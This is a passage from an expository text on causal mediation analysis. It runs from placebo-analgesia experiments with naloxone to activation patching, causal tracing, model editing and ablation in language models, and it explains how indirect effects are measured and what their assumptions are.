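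The interview study has a gap of this kind because all the applicants in its second experiment were White. It tested the second link in people who don't normally experience the first. Its conclusion about Black applicants depends on the assumption that they respond to a distant interviewer much as White applicants do.

### Parallel and crossover designs

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe two designs that can recover the indirect effect. In the *parallel design*, the experimenter randomly assigns people to one of two experiments. The first randomises only the notice and gives the total effect. The second randomises the notice and also sets each person's fear to a random level, which gives the direct effect of the notice at each level of fear. Subtracting the average direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect. In the straight-line example, this is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. In the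 population in the table, it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the parallel design correctly gives zero, whereas the chain suggested 0.2.

The subtraction relies on two assumptions. One is *consistency*, meaning that a person with a given level of fear behaves the same way whether the fear arose naturally or the experimenter imposed it. The other is that fear has the same effect with the notice as without it, for each person and not just on average. Suppose half of the people are afraid only when there is a notice, and refuse to climb when the notice and the fear are both present or both absent. The other half are afraid only when there is no notice, and refuse when exactly one of the two is present. Everybody then refuses with or without the notice, so the total effect is zero. In the second experiment, half of the people refuse under each combination of notice and fear, so the direct effect also appears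 to be zero, and the subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero. Yet everybody would climb if they saw the notice but kept the level of fear they would have had without it. Measured this way, as the total indirect effect, fear changes what every person does.

Without the second assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. If the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no, this range sometimes excludes zero, whereas the corresponding range from an experiment that randomises only the cause always includes it.

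The assumption that cause and mediator do not interact can fail in real data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Brain scans had shown activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people considered unfair offers, and in 2006 Knoch and colleagues altered the region's activity with magnetic pulses. Every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was stimulating them, which makes consistency more credible. However, the stimulation affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, so cause and mediator interact and the subtraction would not be valid.

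The *crossover design* avoids this assumption by testing each person twice. In the first round, a random half of the people see the notice, and the experimenter records everybody's fear and reluctance. In the second round, she puts each person in the opposite condition while holding their fear at the level she recorded. Someone who began without the notice now sees it with the fear they had without it, so their behaviour is Y(1, M(0)), which cannot be observed in an ordinary trial. The total indirect effect is the difference between the average of these outcomes and the first-round average of people who began with the notice. People who began with the notice supply Y(0, M(1)) in their second round, and comparing their average with the first-round average of people who began without it gives the natural indirect effect.

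This design assumes that the first round doesn't affect behaviour in the second, but a notice people read earlier may still influence them. To check for this, the experimenter can leave some people's fear unmanipulated in the second round and see whether they behave like those who met the same condition first. The design also still requires the consistency assumption.

### Interventions that change more than their target

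An intervention is *fat-handed* when it changes more than its target. A sedative may reduce the woman's fear but also make her unsteady, which gives her another reason to stay off a ladder. If the two effects cancel out, she will refuse to climb as often as before, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that fear had no influence. A fat-handed intervention can also produce an effect that does not depend on the mediator. Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a network's activations to strengthen or weaken a property, can have the same fault.

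Fat-handedness violates the consistency assumption. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto write that without it, an experiment that manipulates the mediator provides no information about how the cause normally works. They also warn that strong interventions make the assumption harder to satisfy. For cases where researchers can only nudge a mediator, they propose versions of both designs that randomly encourage people towards some level of it. These versions are informative only about a subset of the population.

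Research on placebo pain relief has dealt with this problem for more than forty years. The cause, X, is an injection of salt water that the patient believes may be a painkiller. The outcome, Y, is pain. The proposed mediator, M, is the activity of the body's own opioids, chemicals such as endorphins that act on the same receptors as morphine. The drug naloxone blocks those receptors, so if the placebo effect works through opioids, naloxone should abolish it.

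### Naloxone after dental surgery

Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978), in *The mechanism of placebo analgesia*, studied patients who had just had impacted wisdom teeth removed. Three hours after surgery and again an hour later, the patients received naloxone or a placebo in random order, without they or the staff knowing which, and they marked their pain on a scale. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *The Really Big, Astounding Experiment That Changed Everything*, the patients knew they might get morphine, which led some to expect relief.

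Patients on naloxone reported significantly more pain than patients on the placebo. The researchers then divided those who had received the placebo first into responders, whose pain fell or stayed the same, and nonresponders, whose pain rose. Naloxone given as the second drug increased the responders' pain but did not further increase the nonresponders' pain. Afterwards, the two groups had the same average pain. Naloxone's whole effect therefore seemed to come from people the placebo had helped.

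The study had no untreated group, so some of the responders might have improved anyway. A later study of 107 patients, Levine, Gordon and colleagues' *Role of pain in placebo analgesia* (1979), partly addresses this problem. Patients who received a placebo without knowing it had steadily increasing pain, as doctors expect after this operation. Level pain therefore differs from the average course, but the average can't show why a particular patient's pain stayed level.

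The more serious objection was that naloxone might itself increase pain. The table shows invented average pain scores, on a 10-point scale, under two explanations.

| Explanation | No placebo, no naloxone | Placebo only | Placebo and naloxone | Naloxone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids carry the placebo effect | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Naloxone adds to pain by a separate route | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In both rows, naloxone appears to cancel the placebo's benefit. In the second row, though, the placebo still lowers pain by 2 points among people who take naloxone, from 8 to 6. Only the last column distinguishes the explanations, and it requires a group that receives naloxone without a placebo. The injection must also be hidden, because seeing it may itself make patients expect relief.

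Gracely, Dubner and colleagues (1983), in *Placebo and naloxone can alter post-surgical pain by separate mechanisms*, gave hidden infusions of naloxone separately from the placebo. They found the pattern in the second row. Placebos could relieve pain after naloxone had blocked the opioid receptors, and naloxone could increase pain without a placebo effect. They argued that these two effects together were enough to explain the apparent reversal.

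Naloxone could increase pain even if it acts only on opioid receptors, because surgery is stressful and stress appears to release opioids too. Hargreaves, Dionne and colleagues (1986), in *naloxone fentanyl and diazepam modify plasma beta endorphin level*, gave 48 patients naloxone, one of two other drugs or salt water before removing their wisdom teeth. Patients who received 10 mg of naloxone had more pain during the operation than those who received salt water, and also more beta-endorphin, one of the body's opioids, in their blood. Naloxone blocks the action of opioids whatever released them, so it is fat-handed if the target is only the opioids that a placebo releases.

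The dose of the blocking drug also matters. Levine, Gordon and colleagues reported in *Potentiation of pentazocine analgesia by low-dose naloxone* (1988) that a small amount of naloxone strengthened the pain relief from pentazocine, an opioid drug. A study that used too little naloxone could therefore alter the outcome without blocking the mediator. In the 1988 experiment, a preprogrammed pump gave every injection, because seeing somebody administer a drug could itself make the body release opioids.

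### Separating opioid from non-opioid relief

One way around the problem is to study a kind of pain that naloxone doesn't affect. In *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, Amanzio and Benedetti (1999) used a tight cuff to stop the blood supply to one arm in each of 229 volunteers, who then squeezed a hand exerciser 12 times. The pain grows until it becomes unbearable, and tolerance is measured by how long that takes, usually 13 or 14 minutes.

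The researchers first checked the test itself. In 56 people who received no treatment, tolerance stayed the same over four days. Another 25 people were given naloxone without their knowledge on two of the days, at 0.14 mg per kilogram of body weight, through a line that ran behind a screen. Their tolerance didn't change either.

The other ten groups received visible injections. Some people simply heard that the injection was a powerful painkiller. Others first had a real painkiller on two days, either morphine (0.12 mg/kg) or ketorolac (0.43 mg/kg), which doesn't act on opioid receptors. On the test day they received salt water or naloxone, which the researchers described as the same painkiller or as an antibiotic. People who believed it was an antibiotic had no reason to expect relief, so any relief would come from conditioning by the earlier injections. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters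 knew which drug an injection contained.

| Earlier injections | What people heard on the test day | Result with salt water (people) | Result with naloxone (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Painkiller | Relief (16) | No relief (15) |
| Morphine | Morphine | Relief (13) | No relief (14) |
| Morphine | Antibiotic | Relief (14) | No relief (16) |
| Ketorolac | Ketorolac | Relief (17) | Less relief (15) |
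| Ketorolac | Antibiotic | Relief (14) | Relief (14) |

The effects were large. The published test statistics imply that the words alone raised tolerance by 0.9 standard deviations of the individual changes, and that the words after two days of morphine raised it by 2.3. In the fourth row, the response was smaller with naloxone than with salt water, by about 0.8 standard deviations of the differences between people.

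The last row is the best evidence that naloxone was not simply making the pain worse. People who were also experiencing placebo relief from the same kind of pain received the same dose, and their relief persisted. If naloxone lowered everyone's pain tolerance, it should have reduced their relief too. The hidden injections alone are less convincing, because the people who received them had no placebo relief that naloxone could reduce.

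Amanzio and Benedetti also found that people who had gained more from morphine gained more from the salt water that followed it. The correlations were 0.63 in the group that expected morphine and 0.86 in the group that expected an antibiotic. The researchers measured both gains from the same first-day score, so chance errors in that score would produce some correlation. But they measured the naloxone groups in the same way and found no significant correlation. When people had received ketorolac instead of morphine, the correlation persisted even with naloxone.

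The evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks in the table. Pain tolerance among people who received naloxone as a supposed painkiller fell slightly below its starting level, and the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), so naloxone may have done a little more than cancel the relief. The researchers also didn't measure expectation, and most of their volunteers had taken painkillers before the study, so what they were told may have worked partly through earlier conditioning.

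In potential-outcomes terms, the naloxone groups show the controlled direct effect of the placebo with opioid action held near zero. In the first three rows this effect is roughly zero. Naloxone alone did not change this kind of pain, so the opioids that were active without a placebo evidently mattered little. Nearly all of the relief was therefore owed to opioids in Pearl's sense, meaning that it would have vanished if they could not act. By inducing the mediator, researchers can test the separate question of whether opioid activity would produce the relief without the placebo. *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* (Benedetti, 2022) describes experiments in which 6–8 mg of morphine, injected without the patient's knowledge, relieved pain about as well as a visible injection of salt water. Morphine isn't one of the body's own opioids, but it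 acts on the same receptors.

Brain scans provide evidence that the cause, a placebo, affects the mediator, the body's opioids. *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia* (2022), a German review, describes a study in which researchers gave people a painful injection in the jaw muscle and then a placebo infusion. Using a radioactive substance that competes with the body's opioids for receptors, they observed opioid activity in two regions at the front of the brain during the infusion.

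### Later experiments and the current view

*Naltrexone during pain conditioning* (2020) calls the evidence inconclusive because opioid blockers abolished placebo relief in some studies, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. Amanzio and Benedetti's results suggest that differences in people's histories with painkillers may explain this variation. The same placebo injection may relieve pain through opioids in one person and by another route in someone else, so a blocker's average effect would depend on who takes part.

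Benedetti, Shaibani and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label nondeceptive placebo analgesia is blocked by the opioid antagonist naloxone*, extended the test to placebos that people know are placebos. They again used arm pain and gave the placebo when the pain reached 7 out of 10. About 41% of the volunteers responded, meaning that nine minutes later their pain was no higher than 7. In these responders, a hidden injection of 10 mg of naloxone reversed the relief, compared with a hidden injection of salt water. Naloxone alone did not increase pain in at least two control groups. The experiment could not identify a mechanism in the other 59%, who had no substantial relief to block.

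The largest check on naloxone's own effect comes from *Minor role of endogenous opioids for acute pain regulation in humans* (2025), a preprint that combines 67 experiments with 2,706 healthy volunteers. Blocking opioid receptors increased pain by 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25), or about 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, and signs of reporting bias suggest that this estimate is slightly too high. A control group of 25 could easily miss an effect of that size, but the effect is also much too small to explain how naloxone abolished the large responses that followed morphine. Experiments on healthy volunteers can't settle how much naloxone adds to pain after surgery, which was the ground for Gracely and colleagues' objection. Across all the conditions the preprint examined, placebo studies provided the most credible evidence that the body's opioids reduce pain.

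## Exchanging activations inside a neural network

The crossover design requires an experimenter to set the mediator to a recorded level. She can rarely do this cleanly in a person, but activation patching lets her do it exactly in a neural network.

### The normalised score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one component of a language model carries the effect of the evaluation note on refusal. She writes two prompts that make the same harmful request. The first contains the note, and the second has an unrelated sentence of the same length in its place, so that the tokens line up. A model computes a score called a *logit* for every possible next token before it produces probabilities. She uses the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" as her output.

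The output is 3.0 on the first prompt and −1.0 on the second, so the total effect of the note is 4.0. She then runs the second prompt again, but overwrites the component's activation with the value it had on the first prompt. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and the output is now 1.0. The normalised score is the share of the difference that the copied activation restores:

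Score = (patched − second) / (first − second) = (1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5

The patched run gives Y(0, M(1)), which is what the model would do without the note but with this component in the state that the note produces. The top of the fraction is the natural indirect effect and the bottom is the total effect. A score of 0 means the patch changes nothing, and a score of 1 means it restores the whole difference. The score is negative if the component works against the total effect, and it can exceed 1 if other components work against that effect.

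She can also copy in the other direction, from the second run into the first, which gives Y(1, M(0)). If the output then fell from 3.0 to 2.0, the score would be 0.25. The two scores can differ when components interact, as they did for the aspirin patient. If either of two components is enough to make the model refuse, copying one of them into the second run restores the whole difference, but overwriting one of them in the first run changes nothing. If refusal requires both components, copying one restores nothing, but overwriting one removes the whole difference. Because of these interactions, the scores of several components may not add up to 1.

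### Why confounding disappears

In the ladder example, people with different levels of fear had also slept differently. But the two runs of the second prompt, with and without the patch, use the same weights and text and are identical until the researcher intervenes, so any change in the output must come from the copied activation.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that studying networks has a major advantage over studying patients, because a researcher can run a network on the same sentence under any intervention.

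The researcher also avoids measurement error, because she reads the activation exactly, and the output can't influence an earlier activation within a single pass through the layers. She can also handle side effects of the cause, such as inspecting the ladder in the earlier example. If the note changes an early component that influences both the component under study and the answer, that early component keeps the value it has on the second prompt.

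A score describes only one pair of prompts, so researchers average over many pairs. The average may not hold for other kinds of prompt, and it also depends on several choices the researcher makes.

### Choices that determine the score

The difference between the two prompts determines which cause is being tested. If they differ in more than the property of interest, the copied activation may carry the other differences too. For example, a model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this example to show why the mediator matters, since a refusal that depends on toxicity is more likely to generalise to new requests. A researcher who compares toxic prompts that mention such a group with harmless ones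 that don't cannot tell the two explanations apart. Some researchers use an average over many inputs, or a constant such as zero, as the replacement value instead of taking it from a second prompt.

The researcher must also decide how much to copy. Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens and consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token's list of numbers separately. If she copied everything in a layer at every token, the rest of the run would be identical to the first run, so the score would be 1 and she would learn nothing about where the effect lies. If she copied one neuron, the score would usually be close to zero.

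Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which parts of a network to test. Researchers can test neurons and attention heads one by one, but n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, which is too many to test in a large network. The properties that people can name also often lie along directions that combine many neurons, and researchers need an additional tool, such as a probe, to find those directions.

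The score also depends on the choice of output. The table shows the effect of the patch from the worked example in three ways, counting only the probabilities that the model gives to "Sorry" and "Sure".

| Output | First prompt | Second prompt | After patching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the logits | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Sorry" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
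| Probability of "Sorry" divided by that of "Sure" | 20.1 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.12 |

The component accounts for half, two thirds or an eighth of the effect, depending on the metric. All three figures are correct, so a score means little unless the researcher also reports the metric.

Finally, patching may put the model in a state it never enters by itself. The copied activation occurred naturally in the first run, but in the second run it appears alongside activations computed from a prompt with no note. Later layers may respond to this mixture in a way they never respond to a real prompt, for instance through a path that is normally unused. The consistency assumption can therefore fail in networks as well as in people.

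### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues introduced this form of mediation analysis in a study of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

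They repeated the comparison with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, which made 2,873 prompts. For professions that people stereotype as male, they substituted "woman" and inverted the ratio. In GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, the average total effect was 112.3. In a copy of the network with random weights, it was 0.12, so the model had learned the association in training.

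To look for mediators, Vig and colleagues kept the original prompt but gave neurons at the profession's position the values those neurons had taken when "man" or "woman" replaced the profession. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. But when they changed the neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all of them together. They concluded that the neurons amplify one another.

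A ratio can exaggerate this kind of amplification. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by 60% independently, their separate effects would add up to 6, but changing them all together would multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, an effect of about 109. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other metrics, so using a ratio may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a researcher who patched single neurons and added up the results would have found less than 4% of the effect.

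A second experiment tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention heads. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small produced as much of the effect as all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. Unlike the neurons, the heads worked largely independently, and the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect.

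The results for heads come from a selected set of sentences. The researchers removed sentences in which the swap had a negative total effect, then removed the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.25 in this set and 0.12 in the full set. The finding that ten heads carry the bias therefore applies to sentences in which the model shows it clearly.

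The word swap in the first experiment also limits what we can conclude about the neurons. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, and it replaces a word that is female only by stereotype with one that is male by definition. The neurons that Vig and colleagues found carry the effect of this substitution, but they may not be the ones that lead the model from "nurse" to "she".

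### From single words to long answers

Mueller and colleagues credit the study with popularising causal methods in a field that had relied on probes. Researchers have since patched whole layers, MLPs, attention heads, neurons and directions. The survey's main criticism is that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and often don't define the causal units they claim to have found. It recommends standard evaluations matched to each study's purpose, and a search for new kinds of mediator.

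Most of this work measures the probability of a single word, but behaviours such as refusal, flattery or writing in verse extend over a whole answer. A researcher could generate an answer after every patch and have a person or another model judge it. In the workshop paper *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out that such judgments are expensive and give only coarse feedback.

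*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) starts from pairs of prompts and long responses that differ in a behaviour, such as answering in verse or in prose. The method measures how strongly each model component mediates the difference, then steers the model through the strongest mediators. The paper tests it on refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing style in three models. For steering through a small set of attention heads, choosing the heads by mediation worked better than choosing them with probes. This supports the distinction between a component that carries an effect and one that only contains information about it.

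Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, extended patching to many tokens to study how steering vectors cause refusal. Vectors made by different methods but applied at the same layer worked through interchangeable sets of components. The vectors mainly affected what information the attention heads moved, rather than which tokens the heads took it from.

### Locating a fact by causal tracing

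The best-known use of activation patching is to study how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it predicted "Seattle". They then added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving that answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. They called this procedure *causal tracing*.

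Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example), recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. The researchers had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, but the effect at the subject was a new finding. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered 6.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

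Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs by restoring an activation at the subject's last token while keeping the MLPs at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, whereas restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention parts instead caused no such change. This suggests that the MLPs in the middle layers do something necessary with the subject's name, and that the information they add is available afterwards. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

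If so, changing one of these MLPs should make it possible to change a fact. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of an MLP's weights as a memory that links subjects to their properties. It alters the weights so that "Space Needle" is linked to a property that makes the model output "Paris", while changing other links as little as possible. In a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues concluded that their results confirmed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. But training a layer on the new fact with a general-purpose method, which assumed nothing about how models store facts, achieved 99.6%.

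### Tracing results do not predict where edits work

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used ROME to make the model state a falsehood instead. At each of nine layers, they compared a fact's normalised tracing score with the success of the edit, which they measured on a similar scale:

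Rewrite score = (probability of new answer after edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

For example, an edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.51 achieves half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

The correlation between the two scores was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The researchers then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

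| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Layer of the edit | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The editing methods changed layers 4–9, but they also worked on facts with their strongest tracing scores in other layers. Many facts had their strongest scores in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The figures in the table partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for the tracing score to predict. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model could already recall. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing score never added more than 3.2 percentage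 points. It helped most in an artificial task that resembled causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. The findings also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and a method that located facts by setting activations to zero.

### Why both results can be right

Causal tracing measures what existing activations contribute to an answer, whereas an edit adds a new contribution. Suppose "Seattle" has a logit of 4 and "Paris" a logit of 0, and that layer 15 supplies 3 of Seattle's 4 points while layer 6 supplies none. Tracing would correctly show that layer 15 carries most of the effect and layer 6 none. But if a researcher edits layer 6 to add 5 points to "Paris", the model will output "Paris", even though layer 15 still contributes 3 points to "Seattle". Similarly, morphine can relieve pain in someone whose placebo response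 does not depend on opioids, such as the response that followed ketorolac.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit to one layer may override what several others have contributed, because information accumulates in the residual stream from layer to layer. In their account, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. They did not test this hypothesis, and they noted a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so one would expect the location of an edit to matter.

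Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If that is right, an edit at layer 6 would succeed whether or not the original fact was there, so a successful edit can't confirm that it was. The tracing results don't depend on that confirmation, since tracing measures indirect effects directly. Hase and colleagues accept these results as evidence about where the model carries factual information, but not as a guide to which layer to edit.

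Researchers have continued to use causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which studied how edits damage a model's other knowledge, used four editing methods that rely on assumptions about where models store facts. The researchers ran causal tracing on their own two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited that one.

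Later work on changing activations instead of weights found a similar gap between carrying information and controlling behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied two model-task pairs, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model. Replacing the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally produces for the target answer achieved less than 2% of the gain from patching all the remaining layers. Steering the layer by a natural amount was about as ineffective. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively. They evidently did not work by recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

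*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper, describes the extreme case, in which an activation has the same value on every input. Copying it between runs can never change anything, so its patching score is always zero. A researcher might still control the model's reasoning by setting that activation to a value that no input produces, but she would not learn from this how the model reasons.

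Locating mediators can still help control a model's behaviour, as it did for Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. But they changed activations, whereas Hase and colleagues changed weights. Mediation also did better than probes in their study, but that doesn't show it finds the best place to intervene.

### Stating what a patch identifies

Such confusions have led to calls for researchers to say exactly what their experiments establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims using Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals about a particular case. It uses refusal as an example to explain which claims the evidence on each rung supports.

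| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new attempts to trick the model |
| For one prompt, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

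They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems to conflict with Vig and colleagues' view that researchers can run a network under any intervention, but the two positions are compatible if the disagreement is about how to describe the intervention. A researcher who specifies which numbers to replace can run the network and see what happens. But to find out what the model would have done had it not recognised a test, she must first know which numbers constitute that recognition.

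The available data may not settle that question. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can identify some mixture of the two but cannot separate them. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the researchers need a case in which only one changes.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim, as economists do. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric must capture the behaviour in question.

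A patching score is exact for the prompts, component and metric the researcher chose, and she can compute it without the first two assumptions. She needs them to claim that she has found the mechanism behind the behaviour, and she needs the third to give the result a name, such as "gender bias" or "refusal".

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on the internal workings of neural networks to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, and three examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing it from the assumptions the claim needed, and three others did so in part. The two that made this distinction were both mainly about failures of such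 measures.

The ten-paper audit shows that prominent studies have left these assumptions unstated, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again report that none had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known which sections the papers contained. The coders' agreement on how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions was also little better than chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

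Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract should say whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy behind it. The main text should list each assumption with the evidence for it, test it or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They concede that this could turn into boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists.

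### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention's success on the tested prompts may not carry over to others. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that causal findings nevertheless carry over better than correlations do. They tried to predict whether a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a question correctly after they changed it in some irrelevant way, such as by adding typing errors or translating part of it.

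Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed and tested. In one task, for example, the model says whether an item's price lies between two amounts, which requires comparing the price with each of them. Huang and colleagues located activations that carry the results of intermediate steps like these comparisons. To predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly, they copied one of these activations from its run on that question into runs on questions it had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the mechanism implied, they predicted a correct answer.

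They compared this method with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, and with probes they had trained to tell correct from incorrect answers. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes in the table read the last token of the prompt.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Patching |
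|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing between two names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Choosing between two names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

On familiar questions about prices, the probe was the most accurate of the three. When the researchers changed the currency, the probe's accuracy fell most of the way to chance, while the patching method lost little. Across all the tasks, the patching method was best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings and improved on the earlier methods by 13.84% on average. This would be expected if the probes had partly learned by-products that accompany correct answers on familiar questions but do not produce them.

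The advantage depends on knowing the mechanism. On the multiple-choice exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra, patching was slightly worse than confidence for familiar questions and only slightly better when the researchers added distracting text. Huang and colleagues attribute these weak results to limited knowledge of how the model answers such varied questions. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly even when its answer is wrong.

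## What removing a part can show

Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that had already been proposed. When there is no proposed mechanism, researchers often begin by looking at what stops working when a part is removed. Neurologists study people who have lost a brain region, and neural network researchers use *ablation*, which replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average or an unrelated value.

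A radio goes silent when somebody cuts its power cord, so the cord is *necessary* for the radio to play. It isn't *sufficient*, because supplying power doesn't produce music without a working tuner and speaker. It also doesn't *perform the function* of turning radio waves into sound. A removal study directly tests necessity at best, although its result can also seem to show that the part is sufficient or performs the function.

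### Two switches

A lamp has two switches, A and B. Either switch alone may be enough to light it, or both may have to be on.

| Test | Either switch is enough | Both switches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on | Lit | Lit |
| Turn A off, leave B on | Lit | Dark |
| A and B off | Dark | Dark |
| Turn A on, leave B off | Lit | Dark |

As with the pairs of components in the patching example, removing A and restoring A lead to opposite conclusions about each lamp. An experimenter who only removed A would conclude that it was irrelevant to one lamp and fully controlled the other, although A matters as much as B in both.

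Removing a mediator while the cause is present gives the total indirect effect, and restoring it while the cause is absent gives Pearl's natural indirect effect. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) treats the first as a measure of necessity and the second as a measure of sufficiency. But it uses the name "natural indirect effect" for the removal measure, so readers comparing papers need to check the formulas.

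A standard example from the study of causation illustrates a related problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw doesn't change the outcome, even though her rock broke the bottle. The solution is to remove Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle survives.

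This solution works for a backup that was idle, but not for the lamp. Switch B was on all along, so holding it fixed keeps the lamp lit whatever happens to A. The experimenter has to turn both switches off to see that they affect the lamp.

### A woman who did not fear snakes

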